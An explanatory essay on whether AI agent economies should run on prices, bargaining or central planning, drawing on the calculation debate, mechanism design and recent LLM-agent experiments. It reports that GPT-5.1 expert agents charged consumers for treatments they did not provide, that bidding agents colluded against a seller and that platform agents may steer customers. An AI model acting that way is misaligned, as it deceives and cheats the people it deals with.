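# Would Economies of AI Agents Run on Prices, Bargaining or Central Planning?

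## The economic calculation debate and its three answers

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions over many steps towards a goal someone has given it. People and firms have begun to use such agents to buy, sell and share resources. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Agents with different principals will often compete for scarce resources such as computing power, a delivery slot or an hour of a specialist's attention. To settle who gets a resource, the seller could raise the price until enough agents drop out, the agents could bargain with one another, or each agent could report its needs to a single decision-maker, which would then divide up the supply.

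In the twentieth century, economists argued over much the same choice for whole countries. Their dispute, usually called the economic (or socialist) calculation debate, began over whether a state that owned every factory could decide sensibly what to make and how. It bears on AI agents because both sides had to explain what prices do and what a planner would need to manage without them.

### The debate from 1920 to 1967

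*The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) traces the debate to an article that Ludwig von Mises, an economist at the Austrian chamber of commerce, wrote in reply to Otto Neurath. Neurath, who ran Munich's office for central economic planning in 1918 and 1919, wanted an economy without money, in which planners would calculate directly in physical quantities.

Mises (1920) argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that if the state owns all capital goods (the machines, raw materials and half-finished parts used to make other things), nobody exchanges them, so they have no prices. He accepted that citizens could still swap their rations, such as beer for soft drinks, and use money to do it. He also accepted that a planner could see without arithmetic that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. But to decide whether to build a railway,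 the planner would have to compare the savings in transport with the labour, iron, coal and machinery the line would use up, and one cannot subtract tonnes of coal from hours of work. Prices put all of these into one unit. Without them, the state could still order the railway built, but it would be guessing whether the line was worth building.

Marxists proposed another common unit, the hour of labour. Mises tested it on two products, P and Q. P takes eight hours of work plus two units of a raw material, and Q takes nine hours plus one unit. Each unit of the material takes an hour to produce, so both products embody ten hours of labour. A planner who counts only hours would therefore treat them as equal, even if the material is scarce and P uses twice as much of it.

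Boettke and colleagues, who side with Mises, summarize his argument in three steps. Without private property in the means of production, there is no market for them. Without that market, no prices reflect how scarce they are, and without such prices, nobody can calculate. Their own example is a railway with platinum rails. An engineer might well prefer platinum, and would know to use steel only because of platinum's price.

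The first step in this argument, that the owners must be private, is the most open to attack. Mises considered letting a state coal syndicate sell to a state iron syndicate, but ruled it out because he held that no price can form unless each syndicate owns what it trades. He asserted this more than he proved it. He also allowed two exceptions to his whole argument: a household small enough for one person to oversee, and an imaginary economy in which nothing ever changes.

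Enrico Barone showed in 1908 that a system of simultaneous equations could describe a socialist economy in equilibrium, with supply equal to demand for every good, and that solving it would give the right prices. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, the Polish economist Oskar Lange (1936) answered that nobody had to, because a Central Planning Board could find the prices by trial and error. Consumer goods would stay on an open market. The board would announce prices for everything else, starting from any figures it liked. The managers of state firms would treat those prices as given, choose the cheapest way to produce, and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it would sell for. If they then asked for more steel than existed, the board would raise the price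 of steel; if steel piled up, the board would lower it.

Hayek criticised an obvious weakness in the scheme in 1940. Jacek Kochanowicz, in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises, summarises the objection by asking what would motivate the managers to follow the rules and who would stop them from cheating. Checking their calculations would take an army of controllers, who would have to work out what each firm could have done as well as what it did.

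Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, then shifted the argument away from equations. He wrote that everybody plans, and that the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should each plan for themselves. He argued that the better system is the one that makes fuller use of what people already know. Much of this is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing about an idle machine, a surplus that could cover a shortage, or space on a half-empty ship, rather than scientific knowledge that a panel of experts could master. Such facts change daily, and they are hard to collect because statistics lump together items whose differences in location and quality may matter to a particular decision. The person on the spot therefore has to decide, but also needs some information about the wider economy, which prices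 provide. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of users economise on the metal without knowing or needing to know why.

Hayek concedes in the essay that even a single mind with all the facts would have to attach a number to each scarce resource to avoid reworking the whole plan at every small change. Economists call this number a shadow price, meaning the value that one more unit of the resource would add to the best plan. A planner therefore also needs something like prices, a point the later debate tended to overlook. The two camps disagree about whether these numbers can be calculated or can only emerge from trade among people who each know some of the facts.

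In 1967 Lange remarked that if he were rewriting his old essay, his answer to Hayek and Robbins would be "so what's the trouble?" A computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He now saw the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. It was slow, it overshot, it might never settle (he noted that his 1936 scheme had simply assumed it would), and every price change along the way made some people richer and others poorer. He did not want to abolish it, because some problems were too large for any computer, or for any computer a state could afford, and because consumer goods already had working markets, which would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. But he thought the computer could do something for long-term investment that no market could. Current prices reflect current conditions, which a big investment changes, so the planner should calculate future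 shadow prices instead.

In his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises, Yuri Maltsev repeats a quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that a fully balanced and detailed plan for the following year would be ready, with the help of computers, in 30,000 years. Faster computers weaken this objection to planning, but not the one in Hayek's 1945 essay. In a 2023 reply to Lange, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela say that Lange mistook a problem of knowledge for one of computation. This seems right about his 1967 essay, which explains how quickly a computer would solve the equations but never how it would get the figures in them. The essay cannot settle the harder question of whether AI can now gather those figures.

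### Three arrangements for ten hours of computing time

To distinguish the options, suppose ten hours of computing time are for sale tonight and three AI agents with different principals want them. Each has four hours of urgent work and four hours of less urgent work.

| Agent | Value of each of its first four hours | Value of each of its next four hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 2 |
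| C | 5 | 1 |

Each of them can use at most eight hours, so together they could use 24, but only ten are available. Mises would probably have agreed that a case this small doesn't need prices, but it is large enough to show what each arrangement requires of the parties.

Under a *price mechanism*, agents decide for themselves how much to buy or sell, and prices move until supply meets demand. Auctions count as price mechanisms. Agents receive prices and reply with the quantities they want, which is how *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, a paper on how organisations share out resources, describes the schemes of Barone and Lange. If agent A is told that an hour costs 6, it asks for four hours, and nobody learns that it would have paid 9. A later theorem makes precise how little information prices need.

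*Bargaining* means that agents settle terms directly with one another through offers and counteroffers. The message is an offer that concerns only the agents making the deal. If A had already bought eight of the hours, B might offer A 10 for two of them. Participants in the calculation debate paid little attention to bargaining, which gained its standing in economics largely through the later work of Ronald Coase.

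In *central planning*, one decision-maker collects information and assigns resources or tasks to everyone. Each participant's message to the planner is a full report. A sends both of its values and the number of hours each applies to, B and C do the same, and each receives an assignment that leaves it nothing to choose. A planner that is itself an AI agent and plans for a whole group of users or agents will usually be called a *coordinator* here.

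These definitions depend on who makes the decisions, regardless of ownership. Lange's 1936 board therefore ran a price mechanism even though the state owned the factories, because the managers chose their own quantities. His 1967 computer comes much closer to central planning.

The usual yardstick for comparing the arrangements is *efficiency*, the total value an allocation achieves as a share of the maximum possible. Giving eight hours to A and two to C yields a total of 58 (four hours at 9, four at 3, two at 5). Giving those last two hours to B instead yields 62, so the first split cannot be fully efficient. Payments between agents don't count towards efficiency, because they only move money from one party to another. Fairness doesn't count either, since A's 9 may mean that its work matters more or only that its principal is richer. Mises himself warned that calculations in money leave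 things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall spoiled by a waterworks.

Reaching an allocation also involves *transaction costs*, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Suppose A holds a fifth hour, worth 3 to it, while C has none and would value one at 5. Moving the hour to C adds 2, so if arranging the move costs more than 2, the hour should stay with A. These costs can grow quickly with the number of parties. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that *n* parties who all deal with one another need *n*(*n* − 1) links, counting each direction separately, whereas *n* parties who all deal with a centre need only *n*. For three agents that is six links against three, and for a hundred it is 9,900 against 100. They offer this as a point in favour of central control, but an auctioneer is also a centre, so the comparison is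 a reason to avoid bargaining but does little to decide between prices and planning.

No participant would see the whole table above. Each agent knows its own row, which is *private information*, meaning something one party knows and others cannot verify. An agent may therefore gain by misreporting its valuation. If A expects to be charged whatever it says an hour is worth, it does better to say 6 than 9. If a planner gives free hours to whoever reports the greatest need, A does better to say 90.

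### What differs when the traders are software

Unlike Lange's managers and Hayek's shipper, an AI agent can be copied by its operator, along with whatever it has stored. This weakens the tie between knowledge and the person on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI turns a growing share of local know-how into databases and model weights, which a centre can store and duplicate at almost no cost, and they think Walmart's analysts may now know a neighbourhood's shoppers better than a shopkeeper once did. Copying also makes it hard to count participants. Suppose the seller of the ten hours splits them equally among all the agents that ask for them. With three agents, each gets three hours and twenty minutes. If A's principal sends two copies of A instead of one, each of the four agents gets two and a half hours, and that principal gets five in total.

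Software agents also work from written instructions and exchange messages that their operators can keep. A planner with access to these records could check an agent's report against them, which no controller could do with a factory manager's private thoughts. But A's principal has good reason to keep the records private, because a seller who found the figure 9 in them would charge something close to it.

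Much of Lange's 1967 case against the market was that it finds prices slowly and through real transactions, so people gain and lose before prices settle. AI agents can respond to a long series of trial prices before anyone pays for anything. A market of such agents has most of the speed he claimed for the computer, so the choice between markets and computerized planning has to rest on other grounds.

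The principals' interests still conflict, so incentives matter even when the buyers are AI agents. A, B and C might be three copies of the same model, equally fast and well informed, but they would be working for three firms that each want the hours. An agent that serves its principal faithfully has the same reason as a human buyer to misstate what an hour is worth, unless the rules reward honesty or its principal tells it to be honest. The market socialists of the 1930s tended to dismiss such problems. One of them, the British economist E. F. Durbin, wrote "No truck with incentive talk" on the first page of his lecture notes on socialist planning, as Boettke and colleagues found in his archive.

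## The case for prices

The seller of the ten hours can find the best use for them without seeing the table of values. Suppose it starts at a price of 4 an hour and asks each agent how many hours it wants. Each asks for four, because its urgent hours are worth more than 4 and its other hours are worth less. That makes twelve hours, two more than the seller has, so it raises the price to 6. C drops out and demand falls to eight, so the seller tries 5. A and B still want four hours each. C's urgent hours are worth exactly 5, so it would accept any number from zero to four, and the seller sells it the remaining two. The total value is 4 × 9 + 4 × 7 + 2 × 5 = 74. No other split does better, because these are the ten most valuable hours in the table.

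In that last round the seller sent out one number and got three back, and A didn't need to know that B and C existed. No agent had to be told how many hours to take, because at a price of 5 each wanted exactly the hours it got. Together the three paid 50, which left A with a gain of 16, B with 8 and C with none.

Finding the price took three prices and nine replies, or twelve numbers in all. That is the same number a planner would receive in three full reports, with two values and two quantities from each agent. In a market this small, prices help more by keeping agents' information private than by reducing communication. The comparison changes if each agent has twenty kinds of work, each with a different value, because a full report then takes forty numbers while a reply to a price still takes one.

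### How small the messages can be

Economists later turned Hayek's remarks about how little each participant needs to know into a theorem. Maskin (2015) recounts in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design* that the planning debate directly inspired Leonid Hurwicz, the founder of mechanism design. Researchers in this field start from the outcomes people want and ask which institutions would produce them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that Hurwicz proposed in 1960 to treat every institution as a communication system. Participants send messages to one another or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome. An auction and a planning board are both mechanisms in this sense, so economists can compare the size of the messages they need.

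Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, and James Jordan worked out the answer in the 1970s and early 1980s. Maskin gives a version in which people trade goods in fixed supply. In a market, each person reports how much of each good to buy or sell, and needs to know one price per good. One of the quantities is redundant because the budget determines it from the others, and one of the prices is redundant because only relative prices matter. The running example has two goods, hours and money, so one price and one quantity per agent are enough.

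An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. According to the theorem, any mechanism that always reaches such outcomes requires each participant to report and know at least as much as they would in a market. If the mechanism also leaves nobody worse off than before trading, it either is the market or requires more reporting or more knowledge than the market does.

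*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) sets out the conditions. There must be no externalities, which are effects on people outside the trade. Preferences and technology must be convex, which roughly means that a mixture is never worse than the extremes, so demand changes gradually with price instead of jumping. The comparison is also limited to privacy-preserving mechanisms, in which a participant's message depends only on its own circumstances and the messages it has received. This excludes agents that share a memory, because one could act on another's values without the other reporting them.

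The theorem measures only the messages that settle the outcome, not the rounds of searching that lead there. It also matters less for software than it would have for a ministry in 1920, because an AI agent can send a million numbers almost as easily as one. The argument about secrecy holds up better, since a price lets A's principal keep the figure 9 private without any loss of efficiency.

All of this assumes that agents send the messages they are supposed to send. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that they often have reason not to. In a standard exchange economy, no mechanism can be fully efficient, leave nobody worse off and also be *strategy-proof*, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting its preferences. Markets have this problem too, but it shrinks as they grow. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Robert Wilson's 1985 result on double auctions, in which buyers and sellers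 both post prices. Such an auction pools traders' private information more efficiently as more of them take part. Maskin also cites a 1979 result by Peter Hammond. In an economy so large that no single trader can move the price, any efficient mechanism that makes honesty each trader's best policy must produce the same trades as the market. This is the best theoretical argument for prices, but it applies much better to a market with thousands of small buyers than to one with three.

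### Markets inside a computer

In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed agoric systems, named after the Greek *agora*, or marketplace. Programs would buy processor time and memory from one another instead of having an operating system allocate them. In the 1990s Eric Baum used a market to select rules in his Hayek machine. Each agent was a simple rule for what to do in a given situation. The agents competed for the right to act, and the money they made or lost showed which rules were worth keeping.

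Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt Baum's machine with language models. All the agents in one of their populations run on the same model, whose weights never change. An agent consists of a prompt that sets when it wakes up, a prompt that sets what it does, a bid and some wealth. At each step of a task, the agents whose wake-up condition holds enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the house if no agent has acted yet. Any reward for the task goes to the agent acting when the reward arrives.

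Suppose a planning agent bids 2, an agent that carries out the plan bids 3, a checking agent bids 5, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3, the second agent pays 3 and receives 5, and the checker pays 5 and receives 10, so all three profit. If the answer is wrong, only the checker loses at first. But after enough wrong answers it goes bankrupt, and if no other agent will pay 5 for the same half-finished work, the second agent starts losing money too. In this way, success or failure at the end of a task gradually affects the earnings of the agents that did the earlier steps.

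Agents periodically pay rent between tasks, and those that run out of money disappear. Altered copies of the richest agents or amended versions of failed ones replace them. Each newcomer gets a fixed bid slightly above the highest rival bid, which guarantees it one chance to act. Agents that bid more than their work is worth go broke, while those that bid less make a profit until a copy outbids them. Qi and colleagues prove that surviving bids end up close to the value of acting if similar situations keep recurring and good newcomers keep arriving. In their tests, fixed bids worked better than bids chosen by the language model, which fits Baum's finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles.

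On MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, a population of agents built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, each limited to short outputs, rose from 15.9% to a mean of 43.9% across runs. The headline figure of 57.0% is from the best run. A "complete" agent, meaning the same model free to solve each problem from start to finish, has an officially reported score of 51.9%, so the market beat the single agent in its best run but did worse in a typical one.

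The evidence is stronger on other tasks. On questions about company filings, the population averaged 52.5%, against 45.0% for a complete agent, even though each member could use only one of four tools. In mapping computations onto an AI chip, the population cut the average product of energy and delay to 39.3, against 43.1 for a complete agent on the same model. Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with every tool to the financial market to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists kept growing.

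The auction's contribution is less clear. When Qi and colleagues removed it from the financial task, the mean fell only from 52.5% to 48.0%. The mean fell to 33.5% when they stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0% when they stopped introducing amended versions of failed ones. These effects are hard to separate because payments determine agents' wealth, and wealth determines which agents count as successful. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from selection.

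Much of the system is centrally controlled, although Qi and colleagues describe it as working without centralized control. The designers choose the reward, the rent, the limits on population size and the rule for setting bids. A central program picks the richest agent to copy, and when an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the program restores the survivors' wealth and runs the task again. Once training ends, payments stop and the frozen bids rank which agents go first. The agents also all work for one owner, who doesn't have to worry about them keeping secrets for different principals. Economy of Minds is evidence that a market can train a team, but it provides little evidence about whether a market can settle disputes between A, B and C.

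*Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) addresses that second problem with a design for an auction platform modelled on real-time bidding for online advertisements. In that bidding, software values each chance to show an advertisement, bids for it and learns the result within 100 milliseconds. In the paper's example, a user wants a business trip to Beijing for at most $3,000, three groups of agents submit packages of flights and hotels, and the exchange ranks the offers and picks one. The paper reports no experiments with the platform. Advertising does show that software working for rival firms can trade by auction very quickly, though an advertising slot is much simpler to buy than a business trip.

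### Auctions with equal budgets

A price of 5 keeps out anyone who cannot pay it, however much they need the hours. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest a remedy based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair distribution. Every user would receive the same amount of a special currency, and their agents would spend it in auctions for shared resources such as computing power, access to private datasets or priority in a queue. The outcome passes Dworkin's envy test of fairness if no user prefers another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

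In the running example, suppose each agent gets 30 tokens that can buy only tonight's hours. All three will spend everything, the price will settle at 9 tokens, and each will get three hours and twenty minutes. No agent would prefer another's share, but the total value is 70 instead of 74, a loss economists call the price of fairness. The scheme becomes more useful when the tokens last for many nights. A can then spend heavily tonight while C saves for a night when its own work is urgent, so the outcome reflects what each agent wants most and no longer depends on whose principal is richer.

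Tomašev and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same hour, so equal budgets don't guarantee equal chances. People who have no agent, or don't want one to act for them, get nothing from the auction unless some other arrangement covers them. Societies also disagree about what fairness requires. And because a principal could collect extra budgets by copying its agent, the currency would have to go to people. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways of proving that an account belongs to a unique person, such as iris scans or networks of users who vouch for one another. Each of these methods needs an institution outside the market to run it.

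### Indivisible needs and side effects

Now suppose C's job needs either four hours or none. At any price below 5, the three agents want at least twelve hours, and at any price above 5, they want at most eight. At exactly 5 they want either eight or twelve, depending on what C decides, so no single price makes them want ten.

The hours can now yield at most 70, for example if A gets four, B gets two and C gets four. If the seller settles on a price just above 5, it sells eight hours, worth 64 to A and B, and two hours go unused. A would pay up to 3 each for those two, but at a price of 3, C would ask for its four hours again. To do better, the seller has to charge different buyers different prices or accept bids on whole packages and work out the best combination. Either way, it is doing part of a planner's job.

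The theorem's convexity condition matters here. Ova regards fixed costs, indivisible units and increasing returns as normal in a modern economy, and argues that they count against central planners because they can make the best plan extremely hard to compute. But they also remove the guarantee that a clearing price exists. In a case as small as this one, anyone can compare the possible splits by hand, so they count only against prices.

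Side effects cause a different failure. Suppose C's job is divisible again, but each hour it runs slows A's work and reduces the value A gets by 3. The market still clears at 5 and C still takes its two hours, but the total value is now 68 instead of 74. If A had those two hours instead, the total would be 70. A surcharge of 3 an hour on C would correct this by making C drop out. The market would then clear at 3, with A taking six hours and B four. But whoever sets the surcharge needs to know how large it should be, which only A knows, and A has an incentive to exaggerate.

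Public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay, are an extreme case. Suppose a shared dataset would cost 12 to build and is worth 6 to A, 5 to B and 4 to C. It is worth building, but each agent would like the others to pay and will claim to have little use for it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a solution that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found in the early 1970s. Everyone reports a value to a centre, which builds the dataset if the reports add up to more than the cost and charges each agent the cost minus what the others reported. A then pays 3, B pays 2 and C pays 1. An agent's own report doesn't affect its fee, so it does best by reporting its true value, but the fees total only 6, half the dataset's cost.

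Voluntary agreement does worse. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the chance of a group funding such a project tends to zero as the group grows, if every member must consent. The Academy suggests that this may be why French villages, which required unanimity, drained their marshes much more slowly than English ones, which did not.

### Services whose quality the buyer cannot see

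Unlike an hour of computing time, legal advice and repairs vary with the seller, and the customer often can't tell, even afterwards, whether the expensive option was necessary. Economists call such services credence goods. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested how AI agents trade them, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, for both buyers and sellers.

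Four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the experts can tell which. A cure is worth 10 to the consumer. The thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and cures both kinds of problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and cures only the small kind. Every expert posts a price for each treatment, and each consumer picks an expert or stays out and receives 1.6. Without further rules, an expert can give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the thorough one.

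When the agents met only once, experts with no stated objective and experts told to maximize their own payoff always intended to charge for the thorough treatment but provide a lesser one. Their average price for the thorough treatment was 7 or 8, and a consumer who pays 8 for a treatment that works half the time loses 3 on average. Consumers stayed away and the market collapsed. They all came back under a liability rule that obliged experts to cure every problem. They also all came back when experts were told to maximize the joint payoff, but those experts set prices so low that they lost money.

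Over sixteen rounds, competition pushed prices down and most consumers entered the market, but experts kept cheating. Consumers responded to how high the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave experts. This mistake is clear in the single-round markets where experts had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. Self-interested experts in those markets asked on average 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the thorough one. Their margin was 3 on either treatment, so they had no motive to cheat, yet no consumers came. Experts with no stated objective asked 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and every consumer came.

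Erlei and Meub compared the sixteen-round markets with an earlier experiment on people. The table shows what share of the possible gains each market achieved, counting only gains beyond what everyone would get by staying out. "Reputation" means that consumers could recognise an expert they had used before, and "verifiable" means that experts could charge only for the treatment they gave.

| Traders | No rules | Reputation | Verifiable | Both |
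|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 14% | 34% | 46% |
| AI agents, no stated objective | 47% | 78% | 9% | 50% |
| AI agents, self-interested experts | 50% | 19% | 20% | 35% |
| AI agents, experts told to be fair | 89% | 85% | 75% | 83% |

The agents often did better than people, largely because they traded more often and at lower prices. But rules that help people had unpredictable effects on the agents. Reputation raised the figure for one kind of agent and cut it by more than half for another, and verifiability on its own hurt both. Apart from liability, the most reliable remedy for cheating was to instruct the experts to care about the consumer, but a consumer's agent cannot make a rival firm do that. The results come from one model, so the exact percentages may not apply to others, but buyers that cannot check quality will still be unable to infer it from a low price.

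### Buyers large enough to move the price

The opening example assumed that the agents answered honestly. C could have done better by asking for two hours instead of four when the seller opened at 4. Total demand would then have been exactly ten, so the seller would have stopped there, and C would have got the same two hours for 8 instead of 10. The hours would still have gone to their best uses, but the seller would have earned 40 instead of 50.

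Holding back can also waste resources. Engineers have studied this in the Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly devised in the 1990s for sharing network capacity. Each user offers a sum of money and receives a share of the capacity in proportion to its offer. If users ignore their own influence on the price, the split is efficient. Suppose only two bidders, A and B, compete for the ten hours. Each could use all ten, but an hour is worth 6 to A and 3 to B. Giving A every hour would produce the most value, 60. But a higher bid also makes A pay more for the hours it would have got anyway, so it holds back. When neither can gain by changing its bid (a Nash equilibrium), A has two thirds of the hours, B has one third, and the total value is 50.

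*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2004 proof by Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis that such bidding never pushes efficiency below three quarters of the maximum. The original A, B and C would lose no efficiency. In equilibrium they bid 16, 16 and 8, which again gives them four, four and two hours of computing time, at a price of 4 per hour.

Yao and colleagues also had agents built on Google's Gemini Pro play the mechanism. Agents told to maximize their payoff in the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. Agents given a longer horizon changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on their starting bids. In a third prompt, the researchers explained that bidders could all keep the same shares at a much lower cost by cutting their bids by the same factor, and recommended signalling with a low bid. In one game with this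 prompt, two agents who valued the resource equally cut their bids from 0.5 each to 0.1 and 0.2 within a round or so.

Yao and colleagues present this as cooperation that approaches the social optimum, but their measure of welfare counts only the bidders' payoffs after paying their bids and leaves out the seller. When two bidders value a resource equally, every split is equally efficient, so the low bids only shifted money from the seller to the bidders, much as price-fixing among buyers would. The prompt had also told the agents how to do this. Groups of more than two agents reached the low-bid outcome only when they could see one another's bids. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and never reached it. A seller could therefore protect its revenue by publishing only the total, though bidding might become less predictable.

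## The case for direct bargaining

Suppose C already owns the ten hours. Without a deal, it would spend four on urgent work worth 5 an hour and four on other work worth 1 an hour, and leave two idle, for a total value of 24. Giving up the two idle hours, the four less urgent hours and two of the urgent hours would reduce that value by 14. Four of those eight hours are worth 36 to A, and the other four are worth 28 to B. If the three agents can agree on the transfer, the total value rises from 24 to 74, the same as in the auction, and they have a gain of 50 to divide.

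The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If it is clear who owns what and there are no transaction costs, people will keep making deals until no further deal could benefit anyone, because whenever value is going to waste, somebody can offer to share the gain from using it. The choice of first owner then affects who ends up richer, but not how people use the resource. If A had owned all ten hours, using them itself would have been worth 48, and trade would still have ended with four hours for A, four for B and two for C.

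A market price also sets each agent's share of the gain. At 5 an hour, C would receive 40 for its eight hours and gain 26, while A would gain 16 and B would gain 8. Negotiation leaves the split open, within limits set by how much each agent adds. A and C could reach a total of 62 without B, so B adds only 12 and cannot gain more than that. B and C could reach 52 without A, so A adds 22. C would therefore gain at least 16 and, if it bargains well enough, almost the whole 50.

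### What a negotiation can settle that one price cannot

When each hour that C ran slowed A's work and cost A 3, the market still gave C two hours, for a total value of 68. Only A knew how large a surcharge would correct this. In a negotiation, A can use that knowledge without revealing it. The two hours are worth 10 to C and 12 to A, which would gain 6 from using them and avoid losing 6 to the slowdown. If A pays C 11 for them, both agents gain 1 and the total rises to 70.

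Coase's best-known case has the same form. A rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and trample the crops. If the rancher has the right to let them stray, the farmer can pay the rancher to keep fewer cattle. If the farmer has the right to keep them out, the rancher can pay for the damage. When bargaining costs nothing, the herd ends up the same size whoever holds the right.

Agents can also negotiate over bundles. When C's job needed four hours or none, exactly ten hours would not sell at any single price. As the owner, C can keep four hours, sell four to A and two to B, and charge them different amounts, which yields the maximum of 70. The agents can add conditions too. For example, B might pay A a small fee for the right to take over two of A's hours if B's job overruns. A seller using posted prices would need a separate price for every such condition.

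In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes running much of public life on conditional deals like these. Everyone would have an agent with a detailed picture of what they want. If your child has asthma, your agent would ask a high price for letting a diesel truck into your street, and the truck's agent would work out whether paying you and your neighbours is cheaper than a detour. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital, the price of using the road would drop to zero or below. A city council today can only ban the trucks or allow them, because asking every household for its terms would cost far too much.

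### How cheap bargaining could become

*The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, explains why transaction costs might fall. They consist largely of human work, which AI agents may be able to do very cheaply. Human negotiators have limited time, but an agent limited only by computing power can run many negotiations at once and start them early. The paper's example is an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for summer 2027 rentals. Krier suggests that legal work costing $10,000 today might cost pennies.

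The number of possible pairs of parties still grows as fast as before, but it matters less when negotiating is cheap. A hundred parties make 4,950 pairs. If each pair could negotiate for a tenth of a cent, the total would be $4.95.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect new costs. When an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, employers receive far too many and have to pay to sort through them. Employers also learn less from each application, because the effort of writing one used to show that the applicant was serious. They expect the remedy to be making some messages expensive again. Websites might charge for each post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, already lets its customers charge AI agents for reading their pages.

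Sellers may respond to skilled comparison shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists predicted that the internet would make sellers' prices converge, but they largely did not. One person can also pose as many people, as A's principal did by copying its agent. And many people will use an agent that belongs to the platform they are shopping on. Shahidi and colleagues call these "bowling-shoe" agents, since customers use what the house provides, and warn that these agents may steer customers towards what suits the platform. They leave open whether people will be better off overall.

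Making messages easy to send also does little about holdouts. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a street, each can demand a very high price. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which homeowners privately enter the least they would accept and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that exaggerating would then only risk losing the deal, but this holds only if an owner's figure cannot change the price. Suppose two owners would accept 3 and 5, the developer would pay up to 14 in total, and the club asks for the higher minimum for each owner. If both report honestly, the club demands 10. If the second owner reports 6, the club demands 12, the developer still accepts, and each owner gets 6 instead of 5.

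Krier's second safeguard is a regular tax on whatever value an owner claims, so anyone who claims $10 million to block a project pays tax on $10 million. This would discourage exaggeration, but it would also charge people every year for honestly valuing their homes more than a buyer would. He does not expect bargaining to replace the state. Courts would still enforce the deals, and the law would have to forbid some things outright, such as building a pathogen, because no payment could compensate for them.

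### The loss that cheap messages leave in place

Easy communication is not enough for Coase's argument, because C does not know what an hour is worth to A, A does not know what it is worth to C, and each can get better terms by misleading the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this can prevent worthwhile deals. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object. Each party knows only its own valuation, the two valuations are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure that a deal is worth making. If both can walk away and both act in their own interest, no trading rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money.

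In the standard case, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A deal is worthwhile when *v* is greater than *c*, which happens half the time. If every such deal went through, the average gain per meeting would be 1/6, counting meetings without a worthwhile deal as zero.

Both parties could report to a trusted program, the buyer giving its value *v* and the seller its cost *c*. The program orders a trade whenever *v* exceeds *c* by at least some margin *t*. To keep them honest, it sets each party's price without using that party's own report. The buyer pays *c* + *t*, the lowest value it could have reported and still got the object. The seller receives *v* − *t*, the highest cost it could have reported and still sold. Neither can gain by lying, but the program pays out more than it takes in whenever *v* − *c* is greater than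 2*t*.

With no margin, every worthwhile trade happens and the program loses *v* − *c* on each one. Its average loss is 1/6, equal to the total gain from trade. Raising the margin *t* gives up the least valuable trades and earns the program a profit on those worth between *t* and 2*t*. The average loss becomes (1 − *t*)²(1 − 4*t*)/6, which reaches zero at *t* = 1/4. No rule that avoids losing money on average can do better than this one, which allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, or about 84% of the available 1/6. Seven in sixteen worthwhile trades never happen, but they are the least valuable ones, so the share of value lost is much smaller.

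A simple form of bargaining can do as well as this rule. In a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in 1983, a buyer and a seller each write down a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 therefore offers about 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a gain of 0.2.

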